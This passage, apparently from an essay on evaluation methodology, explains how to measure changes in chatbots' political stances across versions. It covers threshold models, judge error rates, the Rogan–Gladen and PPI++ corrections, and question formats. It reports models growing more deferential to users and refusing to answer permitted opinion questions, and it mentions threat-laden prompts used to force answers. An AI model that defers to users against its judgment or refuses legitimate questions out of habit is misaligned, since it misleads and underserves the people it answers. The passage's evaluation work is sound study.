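Bhatia and colleagues treat neutrality as a value that a model can express, just like support or opposition. They compare this to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. There is a good case for treating neutrality this way, because users see only the answers, and a chatbot that stops defending abortion rights has changed in a way that matters to them, whatever the cause. Some of the neutral training data also seem to have been balanced in substance.

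The other explanation is that the model learned a habit of declining from GPT-3.5's replies. Most of the neutral replies in the training data are refusals, and neutrality rose on topic after topic, as one would expect from a general habit. This is the more likely explanation for most of the 0.38, but the 62% figure describes the training data, and the trained model's own neutral answers could contain a different share of refusals.

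Several tests could decide between the two explanations:

- Sort the neutral answers at each checkpoint into refusals and balanced views. A learned habit predicts that refusals account for most of the increase.
- Train again on WildChat without the refusal-style conversations. If the neutral score rises just as far, refusals in the data did not cause it.
- Put the question as a task that is difficult to decline, such as choosing which of two campaigns to help. A model that has only learned to decline should choose as it did before the training.
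- Ask about something with nothing at stake, such as pizza toppings. A general habit of declining should spread there, and a neutral view on immigration should not.

In another experiment, the researchers generated pairs of answers, one supporting a value and the other opposing it, and used DPO to train the WildChat-trained Llama model towards one side or the other. On abortion, training towards support raised support by 0.84, and training towards opposition raised opposition by 0.90. Neutral fell by about 0.85 both times, so at least that share of the model's answers must have been neutral beforehand. The shifts were similar in size, which suggests that the model had no strong leaning against either side. However, the new data supplied the positions as well as the willingness to state them, so the experiment can't show what the model would have said if it had only stopped declining to take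 a side.

### When the cut-off moves and the view does not

A model can also give a neutral answer because its leaning is too weak to state. Suppose that each time the model answers, its leaning is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and variance 1, where positive numbers favour reducing immigration. The mean represents the model's view, and the variation represents differences between questions and between samples. The answer counts as support if the number is above a cut-off τ, opposition if it is below −τ, and neutral otherwise. This is an ordered probit model.

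Now a new version becomes more cautious, and τ goes from 0.5 to 1.0. The mean stays at 0.3.

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 42.1% | 24.2% |
| Neutral | 36.7% | 66.1% |
| Oppose | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Support, share of answers that take a side | 66.5% | 71.4% |

Support drops by eighteen points although the view has not changed. Leaving out the neutral answers doesn't correct this, because support's share of the remaining answers rises by five points. The higher cut-off keeps only the more extreme leanings, and when the curve's centre is to the right of zero, the ratio of support to oppose answers grows as the cut-off rises.

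The mean can be worked out from the two cut points. Let Φ be the function that gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a number, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. If σ is the standard deviation of the leanings and μ their mean, then

*a* = Φ⁻¹(share opposing) = (−τ − μ)/σ

*b* = Φ⁻¹(1 − share supporting) = (τ − μ)/σ

Adding the two lines cancels τ, and subtracting them cancels μ:

μ/σ = −(*a* + *b*)/2  and  τ/σ = (*b* − *a*)/2

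In the first column of the table, *a* is −0.8 and *b* is 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.5. In the second, *a* is −1.3 and *b* is 0.7, which gives the same mean but a cut-off of 1.0, so the calculation attributes the whole change to caution.

This calculation assumes that the leanings follow a normal distribution, that the two cut-offs are equally far from zero, and that the spread σ is the same in both versions. The percentages alone cannot confirm these assumptions. If the new version becomes more cautious only about support, so that it supports a reduction only at a leaning of 1.0 but still opposes one at −0.5, the formula gives a mean of 0.05 and the view seems to have nearly vanished. The spread matters because the formula gives only the ratio μ/σ, so doubling σ would halve the estimated mean.

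The model also assumes that every neutral answer comes from a weak leaning. Suppose instead that the cut-off stays at 0.5 and the new version refuses a random half of all questions. Support falls to 21.0% and opposition to 10.6%, and the formula gives a mean of 0.22. Dropping the refusals would have given the right result, since support still makes up 66.5% of the answers that take a side. The best correction therefore depends on why the answers are neutral, so it is useful to have the judge record the reason.

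The same calculation casts some doubt on the first invented case, where neutral answers fell from 40 to 10 and two-thirds of the committed answers supported a reduction both times. If those neutral answers were weak leanings, the mean rose from 0.29 to 0.39, and the constant two-thirds is no longer evidence that the view stayed exactly the same. The rise could easily be chance, because with 100 answers per version the standard error of the difference is about 0.17.

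### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Organisational researchers met a similar problem when they surveyed staff before and after training. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguished three kinds of change that can produce a new rating. Suppose employees rate their manager's openness from 1 to 5 before and after a workshop.

Alpha change is a real change measured on a constant scale. For example, the manager starts to share plans with the team, and the rating rises from 3 to 4.

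In beta change, the respondents recalibrate the scale. They learned at the workshop what a very open manager is like, so they now give a 3 to behaviour they used to give a 4.

Gamma change occurs when respondents come to understand a concept differently. For example, before a workshop they might take openness to mean an unlocked office door, and afterwards take it to mean admitting mistakes. Their two ratings of openness then measure different things, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

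For a language model, a shift in μ corresponds to alpha change and a shift in τ to beta change. Gamma change would occur if an older version of the model treated "immigration" as a question about jobs and a newer version treated it as a question about asylum. Both versions might support reducing immigration equally often, in which case the difference would not appear in the score.

Survey researchers look for beta and gamma change by testing measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if two respondents with the same underlying view have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever group they belong to and whenever they respond. The tests are usually done in steps. The first checks whether the same questions group together in both surveys, the second whether each question is related to the underlying view equally strongly in both, and the third whether its cut points or baseline are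 the same. Failure at the first or second step is a sign of gamma change, and failure at the third is a sign of beta change.

In a hypothetical evaluation, a model answers five questions about immigration before and after an update. Support for restrictions rises on visas, border controls, deportation and family reunion by about as much as a single shift in view would predict, but it falls on asylum. The cut points for the asylum question have probably moved, perhaps because the newer model answers questions about refugees more cautiously. The evaluator can estimate the shift in view from the other four questions.

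One question would not have been enough to show this, because each version yields only two free percentages per question, and an analyst can match any two percentages by adjusting the mean and the spread. Five questions yield ten percentages. If all five depend on the view equally strongly, fitting a new mean and spread uses two of the percentages and leaves eight to test.

A change that affects every question alike can still pass the test. If an update makes the model more inclined to say yes, and yes means fewer immigrants in all five questions, the test will count the whole shift as a change of view. Reversing the wording of some questions would reveal the problem. The survey methods also rely on differences among many respondents, whereas a model is a single respondent sampled repeatedly. An evaluator therefore has to get the variation from paraphrases, contexts or assigned personas,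 and should show that the result doesn't depend on which of these is used.

### Softer tone and giving way

A response's tone can lead to the wrong score even when its verdict is clear. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose top comment said yes, then instructed a language model to make those comments more receptive without changing the verdict. In social psychology, being receptive means showing a willingness to engage with the other person's perspective. A second model judged that 97.9% of the rewrites kept the verdict.

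The researchers scored the original and rewritten comments with four existing yes-or-no indicators of "social sycophancy": validation, positivity, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The rewrites scored much higher, mostly because nearly all of them counted as validating and as more positive. A developer who watched only this score would conclude that the comments had become more deferential, although they still told people they had behaved badly. In an experiment with 200 participants, readers rated the quality of the rewritten versions of human comments 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale.

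Isley and colleagues measured deference separately from tone by giving each model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account about "Person A". Each pair of answers scores 1 if the model was easier on the user in the first-person version, 0 if it was harder, and ½ if the verdict was the same. An average of 0.5 means that the user's involvement made no difference overall. Each 0.01 above that means that the share of pairs in which the model was easier on the user exceeds the share in which it was harder by two percentage points.

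Models can differ in tone but show similar deference to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra was much more receptive than Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash, but all three scored between 0.47 and 0.50 for deference. Tone and verdict can also change together. When the researchers simply told Claude and Gemini to be more receptive, Claude's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Claude went from six points too hard on the user to twelve points too easy. When each model instead answered first and then revised the wording while keeping its original judgment, both became more receptive, with deference scores of 0.48 and 0.50.

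When a new release sounds gentler, its verdicts may have changed too, and an evaluator can find out only by measuring the verdicts separately.

Deciding that two verdicts are the same also takes judgment. In one case, a poster had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The first-person answer said flatly that the poster was in the wrong, while the third-person answer called the insult only slightly wrong and defended much of the poster's broader position. The judge classed the two as the same because both faulted the insult. By the scheme above, they share a direction but differ in strength. Isley and colleagues present this example as contestable and acknowledge that another coding rule could separate the two answers.

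### Why counting hedge words is a poor substitute

A faster way to measure caution is to count words such as "perhaps" and "might". Anyone can repeat the count exactly, but the word lists in use have obvious faults. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) counted hedges in answers to multiple-choice questions with a list that includes "but", "while", "may" and "though". Their program matched these strings even inside longer words. "Immigrants contribute a great deal, and admitting more is worthwhile" contains no hedge, yet it would match twice, on the "but" in "contribute" and the "while" in "worthwhile".

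Nikeghbal and colleagues counted more hedges per answer on the questions where models later gave up a correct answer under challenge. They call their lists lightweight proxies and their results descriptive, which seems right. An average over thousands of answers can be informative even when there is enough noise to make the label on any one answer unreliable.

A list of hedging phrases can also include phrases that signal a change of position. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model argue from opposite sides and tested whether a copy hedged more in the three turns after it changed its mind. Two of the three models did. But besides "not sure" and "it depends", the list of hedges contains "I was wrong", "convinced me" and "change my position". A model that announces a change of mind will use these last phrases however certain it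 is of its new position, so they account for part of the increase. Counting them separately would show how much of the increase comes from hedging.

Even an accurate list of hedging words would not show which part of a claim each hedge applies to. "Immigration should fall, though perhaps not this year" expresses doubt only about the timing, while "Perhaps immigration should fall" expresses doubt about whether it should fall. Both contain one "perhaps", so if a newer version of a model moved from the second sentence to the first, a count of hedges would not show that it had become more committed to lower immigration.

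A judge model can take the rest of the sentence into account, and Isley and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. They had GPT-5.6 Luna grade ten features of receptive language, including hedging, in 2,860 texts that people had already rated for receptiveness. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for an established software package that detects such features from the wording. This is a clear improvement, but the model's scores still account for less than a quarter of the variation in the human ratings.

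## Errors in reading the answer: option letters, parsers and model judges

A model judge is the most flexible way to read an answer, but evaluators also use two older methods. For a multiple-choice question, they can look up the probability the tested model gives each option letter before it writes anything. They can also run a parser, a program that searches the finished answer for fixed text patterns. With all three methods, a change of style can alter the recorded answer while the tested model's position stays the same.

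Suppose the question "Should immigration be reduced?" comes with two options, A for yes and B for no. An older version of a model answers "B". A newer version answers "A lot depends on the country, but I would choose B." Both answers mean no.

### Option letters

In the first method, the software gives the model the question and its options, then records the option letter with the highest probability of being the next token. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so this suited models that had only been pre-trained, which are poor at answering in writing. In the example, though, the newer version would begin its answer with "A lot depends", so its most likely first token is "A", and the software records a yes.

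A polite opening causes a different error. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.02 and "B" 0.01, the software ignores "Sure" and records A, even if the sentence starting with "Sure" would have ended with B. The result then depends only on openings that the model would use 3% of the time.

Two studies from 2024 measured how often the first token and the written answer disagreed in the open models of the time. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 414 survey questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in a different order. The first token and the written answer disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest.

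Refusals accounted for a good part of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused in its written answers up to 51.4% of the time, so an evaluator who looked only at the letters could have attributed political views to a model that refused about half the questions. Santurkar and colleagues, who assembled the survey questions in 2023, had left the option "Refused" out of the letters they compared. Wang and colleagues included it, and the mismatch was still large. They also found that version 0.2 of a Mistral model refused more often than version 0.1, a change that a comparison of letters can miss.

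Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between their top option letter and their written answer in most cases, but showing them a sample answer could make it worse. When the prompt contained the sample "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's top option letter was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly over the options. When the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter, its top option letter was C 32% of the time.

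The second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used exam questions from 57 subjects, with the options shuffled and small changes such as typos added. Written answers changed less than first-token choices, but only in models where the two often disagreed. In Gemma 7B, the two disagreed 56.8% of the time, and accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. In a Mistral model, they disagreed 10.2% of the time, the two accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other, and written answers were no more stable than first-token choices.

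Some of the errors arose because the first token was not an option letter. Llama 2's answers began with a space, and Gemma's usually began with the word "Answer:". Reading the second or third token instead helped slightly. An update that changed only a model's opening words could therefore change its first-token score substantially, as the twenty-point gap between Gemma's two accuracies suggests.

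Written answers can also look stable because the model keeps refusing to answer. On the survey questions, reordering the options changed the smallest Llama 2 model's written answers far less than its first-token choices, but this model refused often, and a refusal stays the same whatever the order of the options.

### Parsers and rigid scoring

A parser takes the written answer and returns an option, or nothing if no pattern matches. A parser that picks the first capital letter standing alone would return A for "A lot depends on the country, but I would choose B". For the same sentence, a parser that requires "Answer:" followed by a letter would return nothing, and the evaluator would have to drop the answer or count it as neutral. An evaluator who has seen the answers can easily write better rules, but rules that fit the older model version's phrasing may not fit the newer version's.

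In the survey study, Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 written answers by hand and tested several ways of extracting the choice. String matching was right 55% of the time. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 of the labelled answers was right 99% of the time, and one fine-tuned on only 80 was right 96% of the time.

A classifier trained to read answers can still be less accurate on a style that was not in its training data. In the exam study, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on answers from Mistral and Llama 2 models and also tested them on Gemma's. The smallest classifier, after training on survey answers, read 97% of Mistral's exam answers correctly and 96% of Llama 2's, but only 79% of Gemma's. A much larger one was 99% accurate on all three. Testing the smallest classifier only on Mistral and Llama 2 would have missed its lower accuracy on Gemma.

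Rigid scoring can also make a model look unstable when someone rewords the instructions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and compared the usual scoring with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when scored by option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, probably a misprint for 0.017, because twelve values with a range of 0.17 can't have so small a standard deviation.) Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

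This is good evidence that much of the instability in such tests came from the scoring. But the parser used for the mathematics benchmark, which simplified expressions before comparing them, gave results as stable as the judge's.

It is also hard to apply the finding to political opinions. Every benchmark in the study has right answers, and the judge was given them, so it only had to decide whether the model's answer meant the same thing. A judge of political stance has no right answer to compare against. Average accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. When human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all twelve templates, they found that at least one template changed whether the answer was right for 27% of the questions. On a question about immigration, a similar change could put the answer on the other side of the issue.

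### Sensitivity and specificity

A model judge sees the question and its labelling instructions as well as the answer, so it would probably read "but I would choose B" correctly. It is more likely to misread an answer that obscures its position with qualifications, so its error rate can differ between two versions of a model if one qualifies its answers more than the other.

Two numbers describe these errors. Let *p* be the true share of answers that support reducing immigration, as careful human readers would label them. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of those answers that it labels as support. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of all other answers to which it correctly gives some other label. The observed share of support, *q*, combines the supporting answers that the judge catches with the other answers that it wrongly adds:

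*q* = *Se*·*p* + (1 − *Sp*)·(1 − *p*)

Suppose two versions of a model each give 1,000 answers, of which 300 support a reduction. The judge has a specificity of 0.95 for both versions, so it wrongly counts 35 of the other 700 answers as support each time. The older version's answers are plainly worded, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95. It correctly counts 285 of the 300, for a total of 320, or 32%. The newer version hedges more, which lowers sensitivity to 0.75. The judge then correctly counts only 225, for a total of 260, or 26%. Measured support falls by six percentage points even though the number of answers supporting a reduction is the same.

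The same errors can hide a real change. If true support had risen from 30% to 38.6% while the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.75, measured support would have been 32% both times.

An overall agreement rate will not reveal the problem. In this example, the judge agrees with the true labels on 95% of the older version's answers and 89% of the newer version's, or 92% overall. Bhatia and colleagues also report 92% agreement in their check of 100 labels, but that figure alone can't show whether their judge had this fault.

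#### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges by solving the formula above for *p*:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

For the older version, this gives (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30. For the newer one, it gives (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30, so the correction removes the false fall.

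The correction works here only because it uses a separate sensitivity for each version. If the evaluator had pooled the human labels from both versions and used the average sensitivity, 0.85, for each, the corrected shares would have been 33.75% and 26.25%, and the false fall would have grown from 6 points to 7.5. Using the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions enlarges any observed difference, because the correction divides it by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge.

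*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an evaluator can reuse one set of error rates for several models under a "judge-invariance assumption", meaning that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. A change in answer format is a good reason to doubt this assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for a model that decides whether two review comments are similar, then applied these rates to pairs of human comments, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. The paper calls its assumption plausible but untested.

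With three labels, specificity can change even when the judge has not. Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of neutral answers for support but never makes this mistake with opposing ones. If 40 of the 70 non-supporting answers are neutral, it wrongly counts 4 as support, and specificity is 94%. If only 10 are neutral, it wrongly counts 1, and specificity is nearly 99%. A model that refuses less often could produce this shift. Separate estimates for each version also cover this case. Alternatively, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge records answers with each true label under each of the three labels, then solve for all three true shares together.

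Youden's J, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-service agents flagged no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23, and no formula can recover those 23 from its labels.

The correction can also fail when there are too few human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

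### What shifts a judge

Several experiments from 2026 kept the answers, or at least their meaning, fixed and changed something else. They show which changes can shift a judge's labels and in which direction.

#### The style of the text

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on 3,822 responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A response may name either person or neither. The judges labelled each response, then labelled it again after a program had added typos, informal spelling or broken punctuation.

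With typos in about 30% of words, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 labels from neutral to one of the two people, and only 2 from a person to neutral. The counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3-8B, 31 and 9 for Gemma-4-12B, and 30 and 24 for GPT-5.4. Llama's changes raise the share of responses that seem to take a side from 44.7% to about 50.9%, while GPT-5.4's raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral label depends on the whole text, while a single intact fragment can be enough for a response to be labeled as taking a side.

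New releases don't usually start making typos, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the error in a comparison of two models. But milder edits also affected Llama's labels. Removing some of the punctuation and capitals changed 4.3% of them, and informal spelling changed 10.6%. A small judge could therefore find more positions in a chatbot's answers when the chatbot had only become more casual. Nobody in the experiment checked by hand that the altered texts kept their meaning, and some judges may simply have matched a garbled name to the wrong person.

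#### A second pass and extra context

A change in procedure can push labels towards neutral instead. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (Beck, Yazdani and colleagues, 2026), models labelled the stance of tweets as favour, against or none. In one condition, the model then reviewed its own label and could revise it. On German tweets about Covid measures, this raised one model's score from 45.2 to 51.6 on a measure that weights each label equally. On three other sets of tweets, the score changed by about two points or less.

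Beck and colleagues trace the gain to a tendency to revise labels to neutral. This was usually right for the German tweets because 80% of them took no side, so the improvement came partly from the mix of tweets. The same tendency would make labels worse for a set of answers that mostly take a position. If an evaluator adds a second pass after evaluating the older model but before evaluating the newer one, the newer model will probably look more neutral. Even if the procedure stays the same, the comparison can go wrong when fine-tuning turns mostly neutral answers into mostly partisan ones, because the judge's tendency then causes more errors in the second evaluation.

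Extra context had the opposite effect. When the researchers added other tweets by the same author, some correct labels became wrong. On a set of American tweets about Covid, more than 90% of these new errors were "favour" or "against" labels.

#### Example labels in the judge's prompt

Evaluators often include a few labelled examples in a judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the labels on the four examples in each prompt while keeping the answers identical. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. For comparison, two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets.

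| Examples labelled yes | Dataset | Judge accepts | Humans accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | NExT-QA | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 | NExT-QA | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 3 of 4 | NExT-QA | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| 1 of 4 | MSVD-QA | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 of 4 | MSVD-QA | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 3 of 4 | MSVD-QA | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

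Three examples labelled "yes" raised acceptance far above the human rate, but three labelled "no" did not lower acceptance. The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because only one set of examples had mostly "yes" labels, and it also had a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the mix could not explain such a large jump, and the result from a set with only one example supports this. They also suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, which is consistent with their data, but they did not test it directly.

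The balanced prompt's acceptance rate is also misleading because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. On NExT-QA the rate was one point from the human rate, yet the judge was wrong on 82 of 200 answers, 40 in one direction and 42 in the other. These counts give a sensitivity of 0.63 and a specificity of 0.54, so J was just 0.17. With three yes examples, sensitivity rose to 0.94 and specificity fell to 0.24, for a J of 0.18. The judge had become readier to accept answers but no better or worse at telling good ones from bad, as if the cut-off had shifted in the threshold model described earlier.

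A judge this weak can appear accurate for one version of a model because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. If the newer version's style changes either kind of error, they no longer cancel and the observed rate shifts. The Rogan–Gladen correction would help little, because dividing by 0.17 turns a one-point error in the observed rate into a six-point error in the result.

#### Rating scales and wording

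*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ratings from 120 judge designs with those of 10 to 15 people per sentence, on each of two rating tasks. The designs combined ten models, four scales and three instruction lengths. Most did well. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the average design was off by 0.11 points.

For toxicity, however, changing the scale alone could shift the average rating by up to 0.93 points. The scale from −3 to 3 was the worst, with ratings 0.31 points too high on average. The judges probably took zero to mean "neutral". A harmless sentence should get −3, the bottom of the scale, so a judge that gives it 0 raises its converted rating from 1 to 4. Longer instructions reduced the problem. Scales for political stance often have zero in the middle too, so their instructions should state whether zero means a balanced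 view, a refusal or an unclear answer.

Judges with similar accuracy also made errors in different directions. On 600 questions with known answers, all 60 designs for that task were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. Wrong answers accepted by a judge made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest instructions and 52.4% with the longest. The accuracy measure is slightly circular, since a vote among the judges settled most of the labels, but the shift in the direction of errors is large. An evaluator who replaced a short prompt with a long one between two releases could record a change that came entirely from stricter judging.

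The work of Hua and colleagues raises the question of how much wording affects the judge, even if using a judge removes the effect of wording on the model under test. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this by changing only the wording of the judge's instructions. Each of 25 judges labelled 880 items twice under one set of instructions and twice under a reworded set, so the researchers could subtract the judge's disagreement with itself under the same wording from its disagreement across wordings.

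Rewording the judges' instructions lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Agreement fell by 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was factually correct, and by 4.5 and 3.4 points for the two tasks of choosing between texts. When the analysis allowed separately for judges from the same developer, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceeded the researchers' threshold of two points. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating for every summary when the instructions stayed the same, but for only 67% of summaries when the wording changed. No independent reader confirmed that each pair of instructions called for the same judgment, so part of the loss could reflect a difference in meaning.

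These results are a reason to use the same judge, instructions, examples and scale for both versions being compared. If an earlier evaluation used different settings but its answers were stored, the evaluator can score them again with the new judge, which takes little work. Even with identical settings, the judge can still be more accurate on one style of answer than on another.

### Remedies and what they cost

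Human labels are the only direct way to find a judge's error rates, and researchers seldom collect them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against human labels. For a before-and-after comparison, the labels should come from random samples of both versions' answers. Timoneda's hand-scored answers came from a pilot with an earlier GPT release, so they can't show how well the judges read the answers of the six assistants in the main study.

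The evaluator should shuffle the two samples together and remove anything that identifies the version, because annotators who expect the newer model to be more cautious may read caution into its answers. They may still recognise a version if its style is distinctive. They should not see the judge's label either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this biases the human labels towards the verdict.

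People also disagree. Ahmad and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 85% of the NExT-QA answers, with reference answers to compare them against. The correction treats human labels as the truth, so it will not fix missed positions in heavily hedged answers if human readers miss them too.

Adding a second judge from a different developer doubles the cost of labelling, but this is usually still far below the cost of human labels. If the judges disagree more often on the newer version's answers, its style is probably harder to read, and those answers are good candidates for human review. Agreement is weaker evidence because judges can make the same errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families tended to do so, and together provided only about as much independent information as two votes. Still, averaging three different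 models' ratings reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37% in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests.

**Rewriting answers to a common style.** Another model can restate every answer in one plain sentence before the judge sees it. The two versions' answers then look alike, so the judge's error rates on them should be closer. But the rewriting may itself change the view expressed. "There may be something to be said for slightly lower numbers" could become "Immigration should be lower", and a refusal could become a position if the instructions don't allow for refusals. In the study by Isley and colleagues, nearly all the rewrites kept the verdict but made blunt comments gentler. Removing hedges may be riskier. The method also adds a model call for every answer, and people need to check the rewrites for both versions. A one-sentence summary loses most of the information about strength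 and certainty, so the evaluator needs to score those from the original answers.

**Combining a few human labels with many judge labels.** Rogan–Gladen is one way to do this, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies a confidence interval for it, along with a method for allocating the human labels so that the interval is shorter. A different estimator, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives it in this form:

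estimate = human rate in the sample + λ·(judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people label 100 of the newer version's answers and find support in 31, while the judge finds it in 27 of the same 100. The judge also finds support in 26% of the 1,000 other answers, so the sample seems to contain slightly more support than usual. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 31 + (26 − 27) = 30%. In practice, λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, λ will be close to zero and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human labels. The method has no small denominator, so it still gives an answer when the judge reports no cases.

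The next table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for the change estimated by each of the three methods in the invented example. In that example, true support is 30% both times and sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.75. The calculations assume 1,000 judged answers per version and a separate random sample with both human and judge labels.

| Method | 100 human labels per version | 400 human labels per version |
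|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| PPI++ | 4.1 | 2.4 |

With 400 labels per version, Rogan–Gladen is slightly less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the share of support. PPI++ is the most precise in both columns. With 100 labels per version, though, its 95% interval still extends about eight points either side of the estimate, too wide to tell a false fall of six points from a real one. With 400 per version, the interval extends about 4.6 points, which would usually be enough but requires 800 human labels for one question about one topic.

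## Asking the same question in several formats

Even a perfect judge cannot correct for a flawed question. Suppose the question is whether immigration should be reduced, and a newer version of a model has only become more likely to say yes. The judge will still record more support for reducing immigration. Reversing the question would expose this flaw, but other formats have other flaws, so an evaluator needs to use several.

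If *Y* is the score in one format, *V* the view and *D* the distortion that the format adds, the difference between two versions is

Δ*Y* = Δ*V* + Δ*D*

A distortion that stays constant between versions cancels out, so a questionnaire that always puts models ten points too far left still measures the change correctly. If the distortion differs between versions, Δ*D* can't be separated from Δ*V* using one format. Across several formats, Δ*V* stays the same but Δ*D* varies if the formats have different faults, so a shift in the same direction in all of them is hard to explain except as a change of view. The equation is too simple for comparing the sizes of shifts. Comparing their direction is safer, because formats use different units and a small change may show up in only some of them.

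The table lists seven ways of asking, with the distortion that each can expose and the one it adds.

| Format | Exposes | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Leanings behind refusals and hedges | Sides the model would not have taken unprompted |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Changes of strength that a yes or no hides | Habits in using the scale, such as retreating to 50 |
| Open-ended question | Positions that appear only when there are options to pick from | Hedging, length limits and judge errors |
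| Reversed wording | Readiness to agree with any statement | Misread negations and opposites that are not exact |
| Shuffled options | Preference for a letter or a place in the list | Little except cost |
| "Not sure" option | Guesses | An easy way out for a model that has a position |
| Task with a choice | Stated positions that make no difference to what the model does | Other reasons for choosing |

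### Forced choice and free answers

Much of the criticism of forced choice in this field goes back to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). It examined the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but have no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

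When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, even the most compliant of their ten models picked an option for only about three-quarters of the propositions, and four models never did. In a sample of 100 answers that picked no option, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and argued for both sides in 63. They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 versions still gave few valid answers or none. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction but stopped complying when the instructions included threats. A forced-choice score therefore depends partly on how a model responds to pressure. If a newer version complies more readily, it will have recorded positions where the older one had none.

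GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model also answered in free text. Ten prompts asked for a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar that took a clear stance, and GPT-4 classified each response as agreement, disagreement or neither. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed in response to most multiple-choice prompts but disagreed in response to most free-text prompts. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model showed the opposite pattern on any proposition. GPT-4's labels matched human labels on 199 of 200 answers, so classification errors are very unlikely to explain the difference.

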